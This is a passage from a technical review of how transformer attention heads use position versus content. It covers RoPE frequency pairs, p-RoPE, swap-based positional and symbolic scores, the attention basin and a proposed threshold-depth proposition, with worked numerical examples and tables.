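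But low frequencies can support content-driven attention. When Urrutia and colleagues controlled which frequencies attention heads could use, heads with access to low frequencies did well on tasks that require content matching. A large norm at a low frequency could therefore reflect content matching, an attention sink or sensitivity to long distances, and we can't tell from Gemma's norms alone how much of each a layer contains.

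### Removing the slowest rotations

If slow pairs mainly carry content, rotating them should be unnecessary or slightly harmful. Barbero and colleagues tested this with a variant called p-RoPE, which rotates only the fastest fraction $p$ of the pairs. The other pairs stay in the query and key unrotated, so they can match content equally well at any distance. p-RoPE is ordinary RoPE at $p = 1$ and NoPE at $p = 0$.

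They trained models with the Gemma 2B architecture from scratch, separately on Wikipedia and on a collection of instructions. The table gives the models' perplexity on held-out text (lower is better).

| Pairs that rotate | Wikipedia | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| All (RoPE) | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| All, with a base of 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
| Fastest 75% | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Slowest 75% | 4.459 | 6.468 |
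| Fastest 25% | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| None (NoPE) | 4.859 | 6.643 |

Stopping the slowest quarter of the rotations lowered perplexity by 0.5% on Wikipedia and barely changed it on instructions. This fits the idea that the model doesn't need them, but differences this small could change with another training run.

The comparison with the fastest quarter supports the frequency account less well. With those pairs stopped, the model did slightly better on Wikipedia than with full RoPE, and its perplexity on instructions rose by only 0.4%. If the model needed the fastest pairs for its positional heads, stopping them should have hurt performance more. The fastest remaining pair turns 0.1 radians per token, so the model may have built its positional heads from somewhat slower pairs with larger norms. High frequencies would then be convenient but not necessary for marking nearby positions.

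In *LeRoPE*, Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with $p = 0.75$ on five model sizes, from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters. The variant gave a small improvement at every size except the smallest. They also trained models with learned frequencies. Training reduced the frequencies of the slowest pairs nearly to zero, as Barbero and colleagues' account predicts.

One fairly slow pair lowered the logits of distant tokens based almost entirely on position rather than content. It completed a circle in about 2.2 times the training length, or roughly 4,500 tokens for models trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) identifies a similar positional band, with periods of about 2,650 to 3,500 tokens at the same training length. These pairs all turn slightly faster than the ones p-RoPE stops from rotating at $p = 0.75$, so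 both findings are compatible with its success, but they rule out a simple division in which fast pairs handle position and all slow pairs handle content. Karypis and colleagues' models share one set of frequencies across all layers, so the learned values give no information about depth.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a much more drastic use of p-RoPE. Most layers of Gemma 4 attend only to a window of recent tokens and use full RoPE. The remaining layers attend to the whole text and use p-RoPE with $p = 0.25$, the setting that did worse than RoPE in the 2024 experiment. The windowed layers may supply enough positional information to compensate for the reduced rotation in the other layers. Some other designs omit rotation from certain layers.

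Google DeepMind presents the choice as a way to save memory on long texts, so it isn't a test of what low frequencies do. It also doesn't rule out positional heads near the output. The last layer of *Gemma 4 31B* is one of the layers that attend to the whole text, and three quarters of its pairs don't rotate. But the rest are the fastest pairs, which all turn at least 0.03 radians per token, and a diagonal head like the one in Gemma 7B needs only those.

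## Swapping blocks of text to score heads in Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3

The norms in Gemma 7B limit how much each frequency can influence attention, but they don't show whether a head's attention would stay in place or move if the text were reordered. In the most direct test of the claim so far, Urrutia and colleagues swapped pieces of a prompt and measured how every head responded in five language models. In Gemma 2 2B, early heads mostly followed position and late heads were more likely to follow content, but the balance also depended heavily on which part of the prompt the question was about.

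### Why a focused head can't be both

For one head and one query, let $\ell_{kj}$ be the logit that the head would give to key vector $k$ if it were at position $j$. In the actual text, key vector $j$ is at position $j$, so the actual logits are $\ell_{11}$, $\ell_{22}$ and so on. The other values are the logits the head would give if the key vectors changed places while the query stayed the same.

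A positional head's logits stay put and a symbolic head's logits move with the key vectors, so for all earlier positions $j$ and $k$ the two conditions are

$$\ell_{kj} = \ell_{jj} \;\;\text{(positional)}, \qquad \ell_{kj} = \ell_{kk} \;\;\text{(symbolic)}$$

Both definitions apply to a head on a particular text, so the same head can act positionally on one text and symbolically on another. For example, if all the earlier tokens have the same key vector, any RoPE head acts positionally, because the tokens differ only in position.

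A head that satisfies both conditions has $\ell_{jj} = \ell_{kj} = \ell_{kk}$ for every pair of positions, so its attention is uniform. Real heads satisfy the conditions only approximately, so Urrutia and colleagues prove a version that allows for deviations. Averaging over all pairs of earlier positions, let

$$D_{\text{pos}} = \text{mean}_{j,k}\,(\ell_{kj} - \ell_{jj})^2, \qquad D_{\text{sym}} = \text{mean}_{j,k}\,(\ell_{kj} - \ell_{kk})^2$$

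The exclusion theorem then states that the variance of the actual logits, leaving out the current token's own, is at most the sum of the two deviations:

$$\text{Var}(\ell_{11}, \ell_{22}, \ldots) \le D_{\text{pos}} + D_{\text{sym}}$$

The proof uses the same two steps. The variance is half the average squared difference between two randomly chosen logits, $\ell_{jj}$ and $\ell_{kk}$. Adding and subtracting $\ell_{kj}$ splits this difference into a change of key vector and a change of position. The inequality $(x+y)^2 \le 2x^2 + 2y^2$ then gives the result.

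Suppose two earlier tokens have logits of 3 and 1, so the variance is 1. If the head is purely positional, the logits stay at 3 and 1 after the tokens swap places, so $D_{\text{pos}}$ is 0 and $D_{\text{sym}}$ is 2. If both logits become 2 after the swap, the head is halfway between the two behaviours and each deviation is 0.5. Their sum is then 1, the theorem's lower bound. Both deviations can be close to zero only if the original logits are close together.

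### From a swap to a score

To apply these ideas to real models, Urrutia and colleagues used attention weights instead of logits and compared them before and after a swap:

1. Run the model on a prompt and take each head's attention weights from the final token.
2. Divide the text into blocks and average the weights within each one. Call the average for block $i$ $d_i$.
3. Swap blocks $i$ and $j$, and measure the averages at the same two places again. Call these $d'_i$ and $d'_j$.
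4. Compare the new pair of averages with the old pair in its original order and in reverse order:

$$s_{\text{pos}} = \cos\big((d'_i, d'_j),\,(d_i, d_j)\big), \qquad s_{\text{sym}} = \cos\big((d'_i, d'_j),\,(d_j, d_i)\big)$$

5. Average each score over many swaps, giving more weight to swaps between blocks that received very different amounts of attention.

Here $\cos(u,v)$ is the cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Because the averages can't be negative, it ranges from 0 to 1. If block averages of 0.30 and 0.05 stay put after a swap, the positional score is 1. The symbolic score is

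$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.30}{0.30^2 + 0.05^2} = \frac{0.03}{0.0925} \approx 0.32$$

| Imaginary head | Before the swap | After the swap | Positional | Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention stays | 0.30, 0.05 | 0.30, 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Attention moves | 0.30, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.30 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Halfway | 0.30, 0.05 | 0.175, 0.175 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Attention stays, weaker preference | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
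| Uniform | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A head's two scores add up to at least 1 on any swap, and to 2 for a uniform head, so they are not shares of position and content. A purely positional head that gives one block twice as much attention as the other still has a symbolic score of 0.80. A score of 0.6 or 0.7 on its own is therefore weak evidence about a head, and it is safer to compare the head's two scores.

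The weighting in step 5 is meant to reduce the influence of swaps where attention barely differs. The weights come from a softmax of $|d_i - d_j|/\tau$, so their effect depends on $\tau$. With $\tau = 1$, a swap between blocks averaging 0.30 and 0.05 would count only 28% more than a swap between two equal blocks. A much smaller $\tau$ would give most of the weight to swaps with larger differences in attention.

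### Names and colours

Each prompt listed 256 people and their favourite colours, one per line, as in "Alice likes the color Red". It then asked for one person's colour and ended with the start of the answer, so the next word should be the colour. A model could find the right line by matching the name, by tracking the line's position, or by both.

Urrutia and colleagues treated each line as one block. They chose nine evenly spaced lines, asked about each in turn and made nine swaps per question. They used instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests.

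Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers with eight heads each. Its early heads tended to have high positional scores, and its late heads tended to be more symbolic. Papernotes' *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention in Transformers*, an unofficial summary of the version published in 2026, gives a median positional score of 0.83 for the first 13 layers and 0.56 for the last 13, with the opposite pattern for symbolic scores. These second-hand figures agree with the trend the paper describes.

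This supports the weakest version of the claim for Gemma 2 2B but doesn't establish either of the stronger versions, because comparing two halves can hide a drop between individual layers and can't distinguish a sudden switch from a gradual change. The late median of 0.56 is also well above zero, so some late heads may be positional, or they may be content-driven heads with only a mild preference between blocks, which the cosine measure scores highly on both counts.

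The positional and symbolic scores were negatively correlated across heads (−0.91, according to Papernotes), partly because of how the scores are defined. If a head gives all its attention to one of the two blocks before a swap, the squares of its two scores must add up to 1, so a higher positional score means a lower symbolic one. Urrutia and colleagues take the correlation as strong support for the exclusion theorem, but the theorem already has a proof. The correlation mainly indicates that most heads were not close to uniform on these prompts.

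The evidence about depth is thinner for the other four models (Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and Qwen2 0.5B and 1.5B). The appendix has heatmaps of their scores by layer for a question about the first line, but it gives no layer averages and doesn't describe a trend. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026), a training study that uses the same scores, describes positional heads in early layers and symbolic heads in deeper layers as a pattern in "many real models". It doesn't report how strong the pattern is in each model, and the two studies share several authors, so this is not independent confirmation.

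### The same model with a different question

The appendix gives average scores over all heads for questions about the first, 128th and last lines. Each cell in the table lists the positional score first and the symbolic score second.

| Model | Layers × heads | First line | 128th line | Last line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 × 8 | 0.50 / 0.70 | 0.66 / 0.60 | 0.77 / 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 × 32 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.74 / 0.55 | 0.77 / 0.50 |
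| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 × 24 | 0.52 / 0.75 | 0.65 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.61 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 28 × 12 | 0.52 / 0.64 | 0.71 / 0.54 | 0.77 / 0.44 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 24 × 14 | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.77 / 0.43 | 0.83 / 0.32 |

In all five models, heads looked more positional the later in the list the question's target line was. The symbolic average was higher than the positional average in four models and equal to it in the fifth when the question was about the first line, but the positional average was higher in every model when it was about the last line.

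In Gemma 2 2B, the average positional score rose by 0.27 between the first line and the last, which is as large as the gap between the medians for the early and late layers. A positional–symbolic profile therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. A single number for a layer, such as the share of content-driven heads, would have to be measured over a stated range of questions.

The heads need not follow a different rule for each question to produce this change. Imagine a head whose logits add a content term to a position term. A matching name multiplies a line's weight by 4, and being the last line multiplies it by 8. Distance makes no difference among the other lines. If each swap exchanges the line in question with another, as the count of nine swaps per question suggests, the same head gets very different scores:

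| Question about | Lines swapped | Relative weights before | Relative weights after | Positional | Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First line | First, middle | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Last line | Middle, last | 1, 32 | 4, 8 | 0.91 | 0.47 |

The head would look purely symbolic on the first question and mainly positional on the last, because only the last question involves swapping text between places that the head treats differently. Many heads favour recent text, so this could explain part of the trend in the real models.

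Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (*Mixing Mechanisms*, 2025) found that Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters use both position and content to retrieve answers, across ten tasks that require linking items in a prompt. The mixture depended on where the requested item stood in the prompt. Their result describes retrieval by the model as a whole, so it supports this dependence on the prompt but not a trend across layers.

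### Scores for each frequency

Urrutia and colleagues also scored each of RoPE's rotating pairs as if it were a separate head, computing attention weights from only that pair's part of the logit. Slow pairs tended to be symbolic, and moderately fast ones tended to be positional. Some of the fastest pairs had high symbolic and positional scores. Barbero and colleagues had linked fast rotation to position in a few heads of Gemma 7B, and these scores extend the link to every head and layer of Gemma 2 2B.

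Head 0 in layer 12 (counting from 0) is in the middle of the model and has all three kinds of pair. The table gives its scores on four swaps for each of three pairs.

| Pair, from fastest to slowest | Turn per token (radians) | Positional | Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st of 128 | 1 | 0.60–0.99 | 0.95–1.00 |
| 84th | 0.0025 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 128th | 0.0001 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The whole head scored fairly high on both measures. Most of its norm was in the slowest pairs, which behave symbolically, but a range of intermediate pairs also contributed.

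The positional pair in this example still rotates slowly compared with the pairs that produce previous-token heads. It completes a full rotation in about 2,500 tokens, while the list of names has roughly 1,500 tokens if each line takes six. It can favour one region of the list over another, but it can't distinguish a token from its neighbour. So "positional" in this experiment can mean something much coarser than attention to the previous token.

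The size of the blocks also affects the scores of the fastest pairs. At one radian per token, a pair turns almost a full circle within a six-token line. It could weight certain tokens much more heavily than others in every line and still give all the lines nearly the same average, so the measure would score it as uniform. In the head above, attention at the highest frequency looked flat from token to token, so the exclusion theorem explains that case well. For other heads, high scores on both measures could result from averaging over lines.

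To test whether frequency affects behaviour, Urrutia and colleagues trained models with only one layer, one head and one rotating pair. Each input had 32 tokens followed by a query. In an index task, the model had to return the symbol at a given position. In a retrieval task, it had to return the number attached to a given symbol.

A symbolic head can't solve the index task, because shuffling the earlier tokens changes the right answer but not the head's output. A simple positional head fails the retrieval task because it still attends to the old position after the matching item swaps places with another. Consistent with this, the trained models needed fairly fast rotation for the index task but could do retrieval with slow rotation or none.

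In a third task, models had to give the number attached to the last occurrence of a repeated symbol, which requires matching the symbol and then using position to choose between the copies. Models with a single rotating pair failed, but adding a pair that didn't rotate made the task solvable as long as the rotating pair turned slowly enough.

These experiments are good evidence that rotation speed limits what a single head can do, but they provide no evidence about depth because the models had only one layer.

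### What the swaps leave out

The scores cover only attention from the final token to the list of names, and cosine similarity ignores the total attention the list receives. The prompt ends with "likes the color", so a previous-token head attends mainly to "the", which is outside the list, and its scores depend on the tiny weights it gives to the 256 lines. The same applies to a head that gives nearly all its attention to an attention sink at the start of the prompt. Some of the clearest positional heads in other studies could therefore receive almost any score here.

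Attention to text structure is also hard to detect, because every line has the same form. A head that attends equally to all the line breaks gives each line the same average, so it scores 1 on both measures. If a model's attention shifted from punctuation in early layers to names and colours in late ones, this test would record only part of the change. Blocks of prose, code or conversation differ in form, so they might produce a different profile. All five models use RoPE and have at most about 3 billion parameters.

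A more basic difficulty is that swapping text changes both the keys and the final token's query from the second layer on, because they are computed from hidden states that earlier layers have recomputed for the new text. In the first layer, the swap only moves key vectors relative to a fixed query.

This could make late heads look more symbolic than they are. Suppose an early head finds Alice's line by matching her name and writes the line's location, say near token 700, into the final token's hidden state. A late head then attends to whatever is near token 700. With its query fixed, this late head is positional. But if a swap moves Alice's line to token 200, the early head writes the new location and the late head attends there instead. The late head gets a high symbolic score because its attention followed the line.

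The test can also score a symbolic head as positional. Earlier layers might mark the hidden states of whichever line comes first, and a late head might attend to that mark. The head is symbolic by the definition, because its attention follows the marked key vectors. But after a swap, the new first line gets the mark, so the head attends to the same place as before and scores as positional.

Both problems can arise only after the first layer, and they could skew the comparison between early and late layers in either direction. Swapping the key vectors within a single layer, with the query held fixed, would avoid both problems and match the definitions exactly. If late heads in Gemma 2 2B still scored as symbolic under that procedure, the evidence for a shift in how the heads themselves work would be considerably stronger.

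## A proposed threshold depth and the assumption behind it

The scores for Gemma 2 2B don't show whether the balance between position and content changes at a particular depth. Yi and colleagues propose that it does, at a threshold layer where content overtakes position as the main source of variation in attention. However, they assume in their proof that the effect of content grows with depth, and their experiments don't measure the balance in each layer.

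### The attention basin

The proposal comes from work on retrieval, in which a program finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. Language models often answer less accurately when the document they need is in the middle of the prompt. To find out why, Yi and colleagues measured the average attention from the question's tokens to each document's tokens. In all ten models they tested, documents at the beginning and end received more attention than those in the middle. They call this U-shaped pattern the attention basin.

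The pattern could come from content if the most relevant documents tended to be at the ends. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) had already reported evidence against this in *Found in the Middle*. They gave Vicuna 7B questions with 20 documents each and averaged its attention over all layers and heads. The U shape remained when they shuffled the documents.

Yi and colleagues then tested whether the pattern depends on the layout of the text. When they removed punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]", so that the documents ran together, the basin disappeared. The first and last documents were still at the ends of the block, so position alone can't explain the pattern. "Structural attention" therefore describes the basin better than "purely positional attention", although Yi and colleagues call it a positional bias.

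They conclude that the models recognise the documents as a set and attend to its edges. A simpler possibility is that some heads attend to the labels and punctuation themselves, more strongly near the ends of the prompt. Removing those tokens would flatten the pattern under either explanation.

A U shape can also arise without any learned response to layout. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) found one in untrained versions of Qwen2 and GPT-2, with or without RoPE. This doesn't conflict with the result from Yi and colleagues, because they measured attention weights, while Chowdhury's profile describes how strongly each position influences the output through all the layers together.

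### The threshold proposition

Yi and colleagues write the expected attention to position $p$ in layer $\ell$ as a sum:

$$\mathbb{E}[\alpha_p^{(\ell)}] = f(p) + \epsilon_p^{(\ell)}$$

Here $f(p)$ is the U-shaped effect of position, and $\epsilon_p^{(\ell)}$ is the effect of content, which they assume doesn't depend on position. They then compare the variances of the two terms:

$$\rho(\ell) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\epsilon_p^{(\ell)})}{\mathrm{Var}(f(p))}$$

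The proposition is that $\rho(\ell)$ is below one before the threshold layer $L^*$ and at least one from there onward. The proof has three steps:

1. The variance of attention is the variance due to position plus the variance due to content.
2. The variance due to content typically increases with depth "as self-attention becomes more semantic".
3. The threshold is the depth at which the two variances are equal.

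The proof needs to establish the second step, but Yi and colleagues don't derive it from the design of transformers or support it with a measurement. They cite earlier work showing that information from different tokens becomes more mixed in the hidden states of deeper layers. But a positional head can mix information just as well as a content-driven one.

Even if content variance grows with depth, there may be no threshold. The ratio could rise from 0.2 to 0.8 without reaching one, or it could start above one, at 1.5. Because content variance only "typically" increases, the ratio could also cross one and later fall back.

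The term $f(p)$ has no layer index, so the equation gives position the same effect in every layer. Any change in the ratio across layers must then come from content. A constant effect of position is hard to reconcile with other evidence. Many models have weak attention sinks in their first layers and strong ones in the middle, and ConViT's learned gates gave position a larger share in early layers than in later ones.

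The notation is also unclear. The left side of the equation is an average, so it can't vary from one document to another, but the variance due to content requires it to. The equation makes the most sense if it applies to individual documents, where the attention each one receives is the sum of a part that depends on its slot in the prompt and a part that depends on its content.

### A worked example

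Suppose documents A, B and C can each appear in any of three slots, and A is the most relevant to the question. Three prompts, in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, put each document in each slot once. The table gives the average attention weight per token, in thousandths, for two imaginary layers.

| Layer | Document | First slot | Middle slot | Last slot | Document average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
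| Shallow | A | 17 | 4 | 12 | 11 |
| | B | 14 | 5 | 11 | 10 |
| | C | 14 | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| | Slot average | 15 | 4 | 11 | 10 |
| Deep | A | 24 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| | B | 12 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| | C | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| | Slot average | 15 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

The slot variance is the average squared difference between the slot averages and the overall average. In the shallow layer, it is (5² + 6² + 1²) / 3 = 20.7. The document variance, calculated the same way, is (1² + 0² + 1²) / 3 = 0.7.

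The remainder is the part of each weight that these averages don't account for. In the deep layer, the first slot is 5 above the overall average and document A is 6 above it, so the predicted weight for A in the first slot is 10 + 5 + 6 = 21. The actual weight is 24, so the remainder is 3. Squaring the remainders of all nine cells and averaging them gives 3.1.

| Layer | Slot variance | Document variance | Remainder | Document ÷ slot |
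|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 20.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| Deep | 16.7 | 18.7 | 3.1 | 1.12 |

The ratio crosses one between the two layers, as the proposition predicts, but this depends on measuring the slot variance separately in each layer. Yi and colleagues' equation gives position the same effect in every layer. If we took that effect from the shallow layer, the deep ratio would be 18.7 / 20.7 = 0.90 and there would be no crossing. The equation also has no term for the remainder. Counting it as content would raise the deep ratio to 1.31.

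The first step of the proof has a further problem, because the variance of a sum includes the covariance of its parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(f + \epsilon) = \mathrm{Var}(f) + \mathrm{Var}(\epsilon) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, \epsilon)$$

The covariance is zero in the example only because each document appears once in each slot. Retrieval programs often sort documents by relevance instead. If the deep layer only ever received the order ABC, the slot effects (5, −5 and 0) and the document effects (6, −2 and −4) would have a covariance of 13.3. The variance of their sum would be 62.0, while their separate variances add up to only 35.3. A researcher who saw only that order couldn't tell whether A received so much attention because of its content or because it came first.

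The ratio also depends on the prompt's layout. When Yi and colleagues tested prompts without delimiters, the basin disappeared, so the slot variance must have been small. The ratio could then exceed one even in the first layer, with the model's weights unchanged. The threshold layer would therefore depend on both the model and the type of prompt. To tell a switch from a slow rise, a researcher would also have to compare how well a step and a slope fit the ratios across all layers.

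### What the reranking experiment measures

Yi and colleagues support the proposition with an experiment on document order. They first record how much attention the question gives each document slot in the model's shallowest layer, averaged over several hundred prompts. For a new question, they put the retrieval program's top-ranked document in the slot with the most attention, the second-ranked document in the slot with the next most, and so on.

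They tested this on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two sets of questions that require facts from several documents. Each prompt contained five documents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the ten models.

| Order of documents | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.57 | 32.75 |
| Most relevant first | 42.63 | 32.85 |
| Most relevant at both ends | 42.85 | 32.10 |
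| Most relevant last | 43.55 | 34.50 |
| By attention in the shallowest layer | 44.72 | 34.72 |

Ordering documents by attention gave the best average on both datasets, but part of the gain may come from placing the best documents close to the question. Putting the most relevant document last gained 0.98 points over random order on HotpotQA, compared with 2.15 for ordering by attention. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the gains were 1.75 and 1.97 points. Putting the best documents at both ends, which a symmetrical U shape would favour, helped very little on HotpotQA and did worse than random order on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

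Yi and colleagues also repeated the reranking with attention from other layers. Accuracy was highest with the shallowest layers, which they interpret as confirming that position dominates there.

This comparison can't measure the variance ratio, because the procedure uses only the order of the slot averages. In the worked example, the slot averages have the same order in both layers: first, last, middle. Reranking with either layer would therefore produce the same prompts and accuracy, although the ratio is 0.03 in one layer and 1.12 in the other. Averaging over hundreds of prompts also removes most of the differences between documents, which the numerator of the ratio should capture.

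A deep layer can also produce a poor order when its attention is entirely positional. Suppose it always attends to the first document, whatever that document contains, but the model answers best when the relevant document is last. Reranking with that layer would put the best document in the wrong place. Accuracy would be low because the layer and the full model favor different positions, so the low accuracy could not establish whether the layer's attention depends on content.

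In a smaller experiment, Yi and colleagues combined two relevant documents with an irrelevant one in all six possible orders. The models answered more accurately in the orders that gave the relevant documents the most attention. This links attention to accuracy, but document order could affect both. The test also doesn't compare position with content in any layer.

### Relevance and format at four depths

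Zhang and Zhang (2026) make a more direct comparison in *The Structural Attention Tax*. They added facts from a knowledge graph to prompts as triples, a fixed format that links two things by a relation, such as "dog", "is a", "pet". Only some of the triples were related to the question. If content affects attention in a layer, the related triples should receive more attention there than the unrelated ones.

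The table gives the percentage of the first answer token's attention that went to the triples. Both models have 32 layers, counted here from 0. The questions came from a test of common sense, and the figures cover only questions that the model got right without triples and wrong with related triples.

| Layer | Mistral 7B, related | Mistral 7B, unrelated | Llama 3 8B, related | Llama 3 8B, unrelated |
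|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| 31 | 10.5 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Zhang and Zhang conclude that the format of the triples draws extra attention at every layer sampled, whether or not the triples are relevant. If so, the effect of structure doesn't fade after some threshold. The evidence is best in the last layer, where triples received roughly 7–10% of Mistral's attention and ordinary sentences of similar length received about 3%. The other layers have no such comparison, so their figures could reflect extra text of any kind. The paper's appendix also describes the related triples as "rendered as natural language", which makes the difference in format less clear.

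The same figures are more informative about content. Relevance made almost no difference to attention in layer 0. By layer 20, related triples received 1.9 times as much attention as unrelated ones in Mistral and 2.9 times as much in Llama. This doesn't fit Zhang and Zhang's statement that the two kinds receive similar attention across layers. In the last layer, the ratio fell to about 1.4 in both models.

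This supports the weakest version of the claim, since content mattered more in all three later layers than in the first. It also counts against the assumption in Yi and colleagues' proof, because the effect of relevance shrank again towards the output. But the exact shape of the curve is uncertain, because the evidence covers only four layers and an unusual selection of questions.

*Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) also suggests that content variance doesn't keep growing with depth. It scores heads by how well their attention separates relevant documents from irrelevant ones, and finds that the best heads are concentrated in the middle layers. If content variance kept growing, we would expect many of them near the output. However, a few excellent heads don't determine the variance of a whole layer.

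Theoretical work also gives reason to doubt that position has the same effect at every depth. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that the causal mask favours early tokens more strongly as layers accumulate, because later layers read hidden states that already contain information from those tokens. Relative position encodings partly offset this by favouring nearby tokens. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds residual connections, which carry each hidden state forward, and derives profiles of influence by position that are often U-shaped. Both analyses concern influence accumulated over many layers, so they don't predict the attention weights in any single layer.

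### Do the effects of position and content add up?

The variance ratio is only useful if attention can be separated into a part due to position and a part due to content. Hsieh and colleagues tested this in Vicuna 7B with 100 questions, each with 20 documents. If position has its own effect, a position that attracts more attention than another for one document should also do so for a different document. This was true in 83% of comparisons. Similarly, a document that attracts more attention than another in one position should also do so in other positions. This was true in 72% of comparisons. Chance would give about 50%.

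If a document and its slot have additive effects on attention, the difference in attention between two documents should be the same in every slot. Hsieh and colleagues compared these differences across pairs of slots and found a rank correlation of 0.76. They also tried a version with multiplicative effects and got 0.75, so their data don't favour either form.

Hsieh and colleagues roughly separated the effect of slot from the effect of relevance by measuring the attention a meaningless document received in each slot and subtracting it from the attention to the real documents. When the correct document was in the middle of 20, it ranked in the top three by raw attention for 21% of questions and by corrected attention for 68%. Vicuna's attention was therefore responding to relevance, but the slot effect partly hid this. The attention was averaged over all layers, so the results don't show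 where in the model either effect arises.

A layer's classification can depend on whether the slot and document effects add or multiply. In the deep layer of the worked example, every document receives 1.5 times its average attention in the first slot and half its average in the middle one, so the effects multiply exactly. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the logits would split into slot and document terms with almost no remainder if each document were a single token and most of the attention went elsewhere in the prompt. The slot variance of the logits would be 0.21 and the document variance 0.17, a document-to-slot ratio of 0.82. The layer would then count as mainly positional when measured by its logits, although it is mainly content-driven when measured by its weights.

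### Han and Ji's split of the logits

Han and Ji (2025), in *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization*, found that the logits of a Llama 3 model come close to a sum of position and content terms. They first approximated the logit between positions $i$ and $j$ with one term for the distance, one for the query and one for the key:

$$s_{ij} \approx a_{i-j} + b_i + c_j$$

The approximation had a correlation of 0.865 with the real logits. The query term $b_i$ has no effect on attention, because it adds the same amount to all the logits of a query.

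In an ordinary text, each key is at only one distance from a given query. A high logit could therefore come from the key or from the distance. To separate them, Han and Ji kept the query fixed and recalculated its logit with every key at every distance $d$, substituting $d$ for the real distance in the RoPE formula. This fills a complete table, just as moving each document through every slot does, and they approximated its entries as

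$$s_{dj} \approx a_d + c_j$$

The correlation rose to 0.947, so the sum explains about 90% of the variance in these logits. A third version, with terms derived from the RoPE formula, reached 0.959.

The derivation helps explain why a sum works so well. In a few slowly rotating pairs, the keys have a large average $\bar k$ and differ little from it. With $R_d$ standing for the rotation at distance $d$, the contribution of such a pair is

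$$q^\top R_d\, k_j = q^\top R_d\, \bar k + q^\top R_d\,(k_j - \bar k)$$

The first part is the same for every key, so for a fixed query it depends only on distance. The second part depends on both the key and the distance, but a slow rotation hardly changes over the length of the text, so the key matters much more. Han and Ji would not expect random weights to produce this pattern, so they argue that models learn it. The pattern also fits the large norms that Barbero and colleagues found at low frequencies in Gemma 7B.

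These correlations don't measure the balance between position and content. The sum would perfectly fit both a purely positional head, with the same $c_j$ for every key, and a purely content-driven head, with the same $a_d$ for every distance. High correlations are therefore compatible with any change in that balance across layers, or with none, and the paper doesn't report them by layer. It is also unclear which model produced the figures, because the paper names Llama-3.2-7B and Meta didn't release a 7B model in that series.

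The content term may also include position, because substituting a distance changes only the rotation and does not remove any positional information that earlier layers have added to the key.

Finally, the result concerns logits, while Yi and colleagues' equation concerns weights. A head could add 10 to the logit of an apostrophe and 10 to the logit of the previous token, while an attention sink has a logit of 15. If the previous token is an apostrophe, its logit is 20 and it gets 99% of the attention. An apostrophe elsewhere, or any other token in the previous position, has a logit of 10 and gets less than 1%. No sum of separate position and content effects could describe these weights, even though the logits are exactly such a sum.

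### Positional kernels and deeper layers

Splitting the logits leads to another way of describing a head. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) studies models that add position vectors to the input, as GPT-2 does, and defines a head's positional kernel as the softmax of the positional part of its logits. This is the attention the head would give if every token had the same content. If $p_j$ is the positional part and $c_j$ the content part, the attention weights are

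$$a_j = \frac{\kappa_j\, e^{c_j}}{\sum_k \kappa_k\, e^{c_k}}, \qquad \kappa_j = \frac{e^{p_j}}{\sum_k e^{p_k}}$$

For example, a kernel might give three tokens shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the third token's content multiplies its share by 6, the values become 0.5, 0.3 and 1.2, and dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.60.

The paper finds first-layer heads with broad kernels that combine the surrounding text into a stable summary, which later parts of the model can use to detect the context. It leaves deeper layers to future work. In the first layer, a position adds the same vector regardless of the text. Later hidden states can also contain positional information that depends on the text, such as which sentence a token is in. A fixed kernel is then at best an approximation, likely least accurate in the deeper layers that a threshold proposal has to compare with the first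 ones.

Even in the first layer, the split is usually approximate. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) notes that it is exact only without layer normalization, which rescales each hidden state before it reaches the attention heads. The scale depends on the token and position vectors together, so changing one also changes the contribution of the other.

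Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, use a method that works at any depth. They split the hidden state at position $t$ of text $c$ into four parts:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}$$

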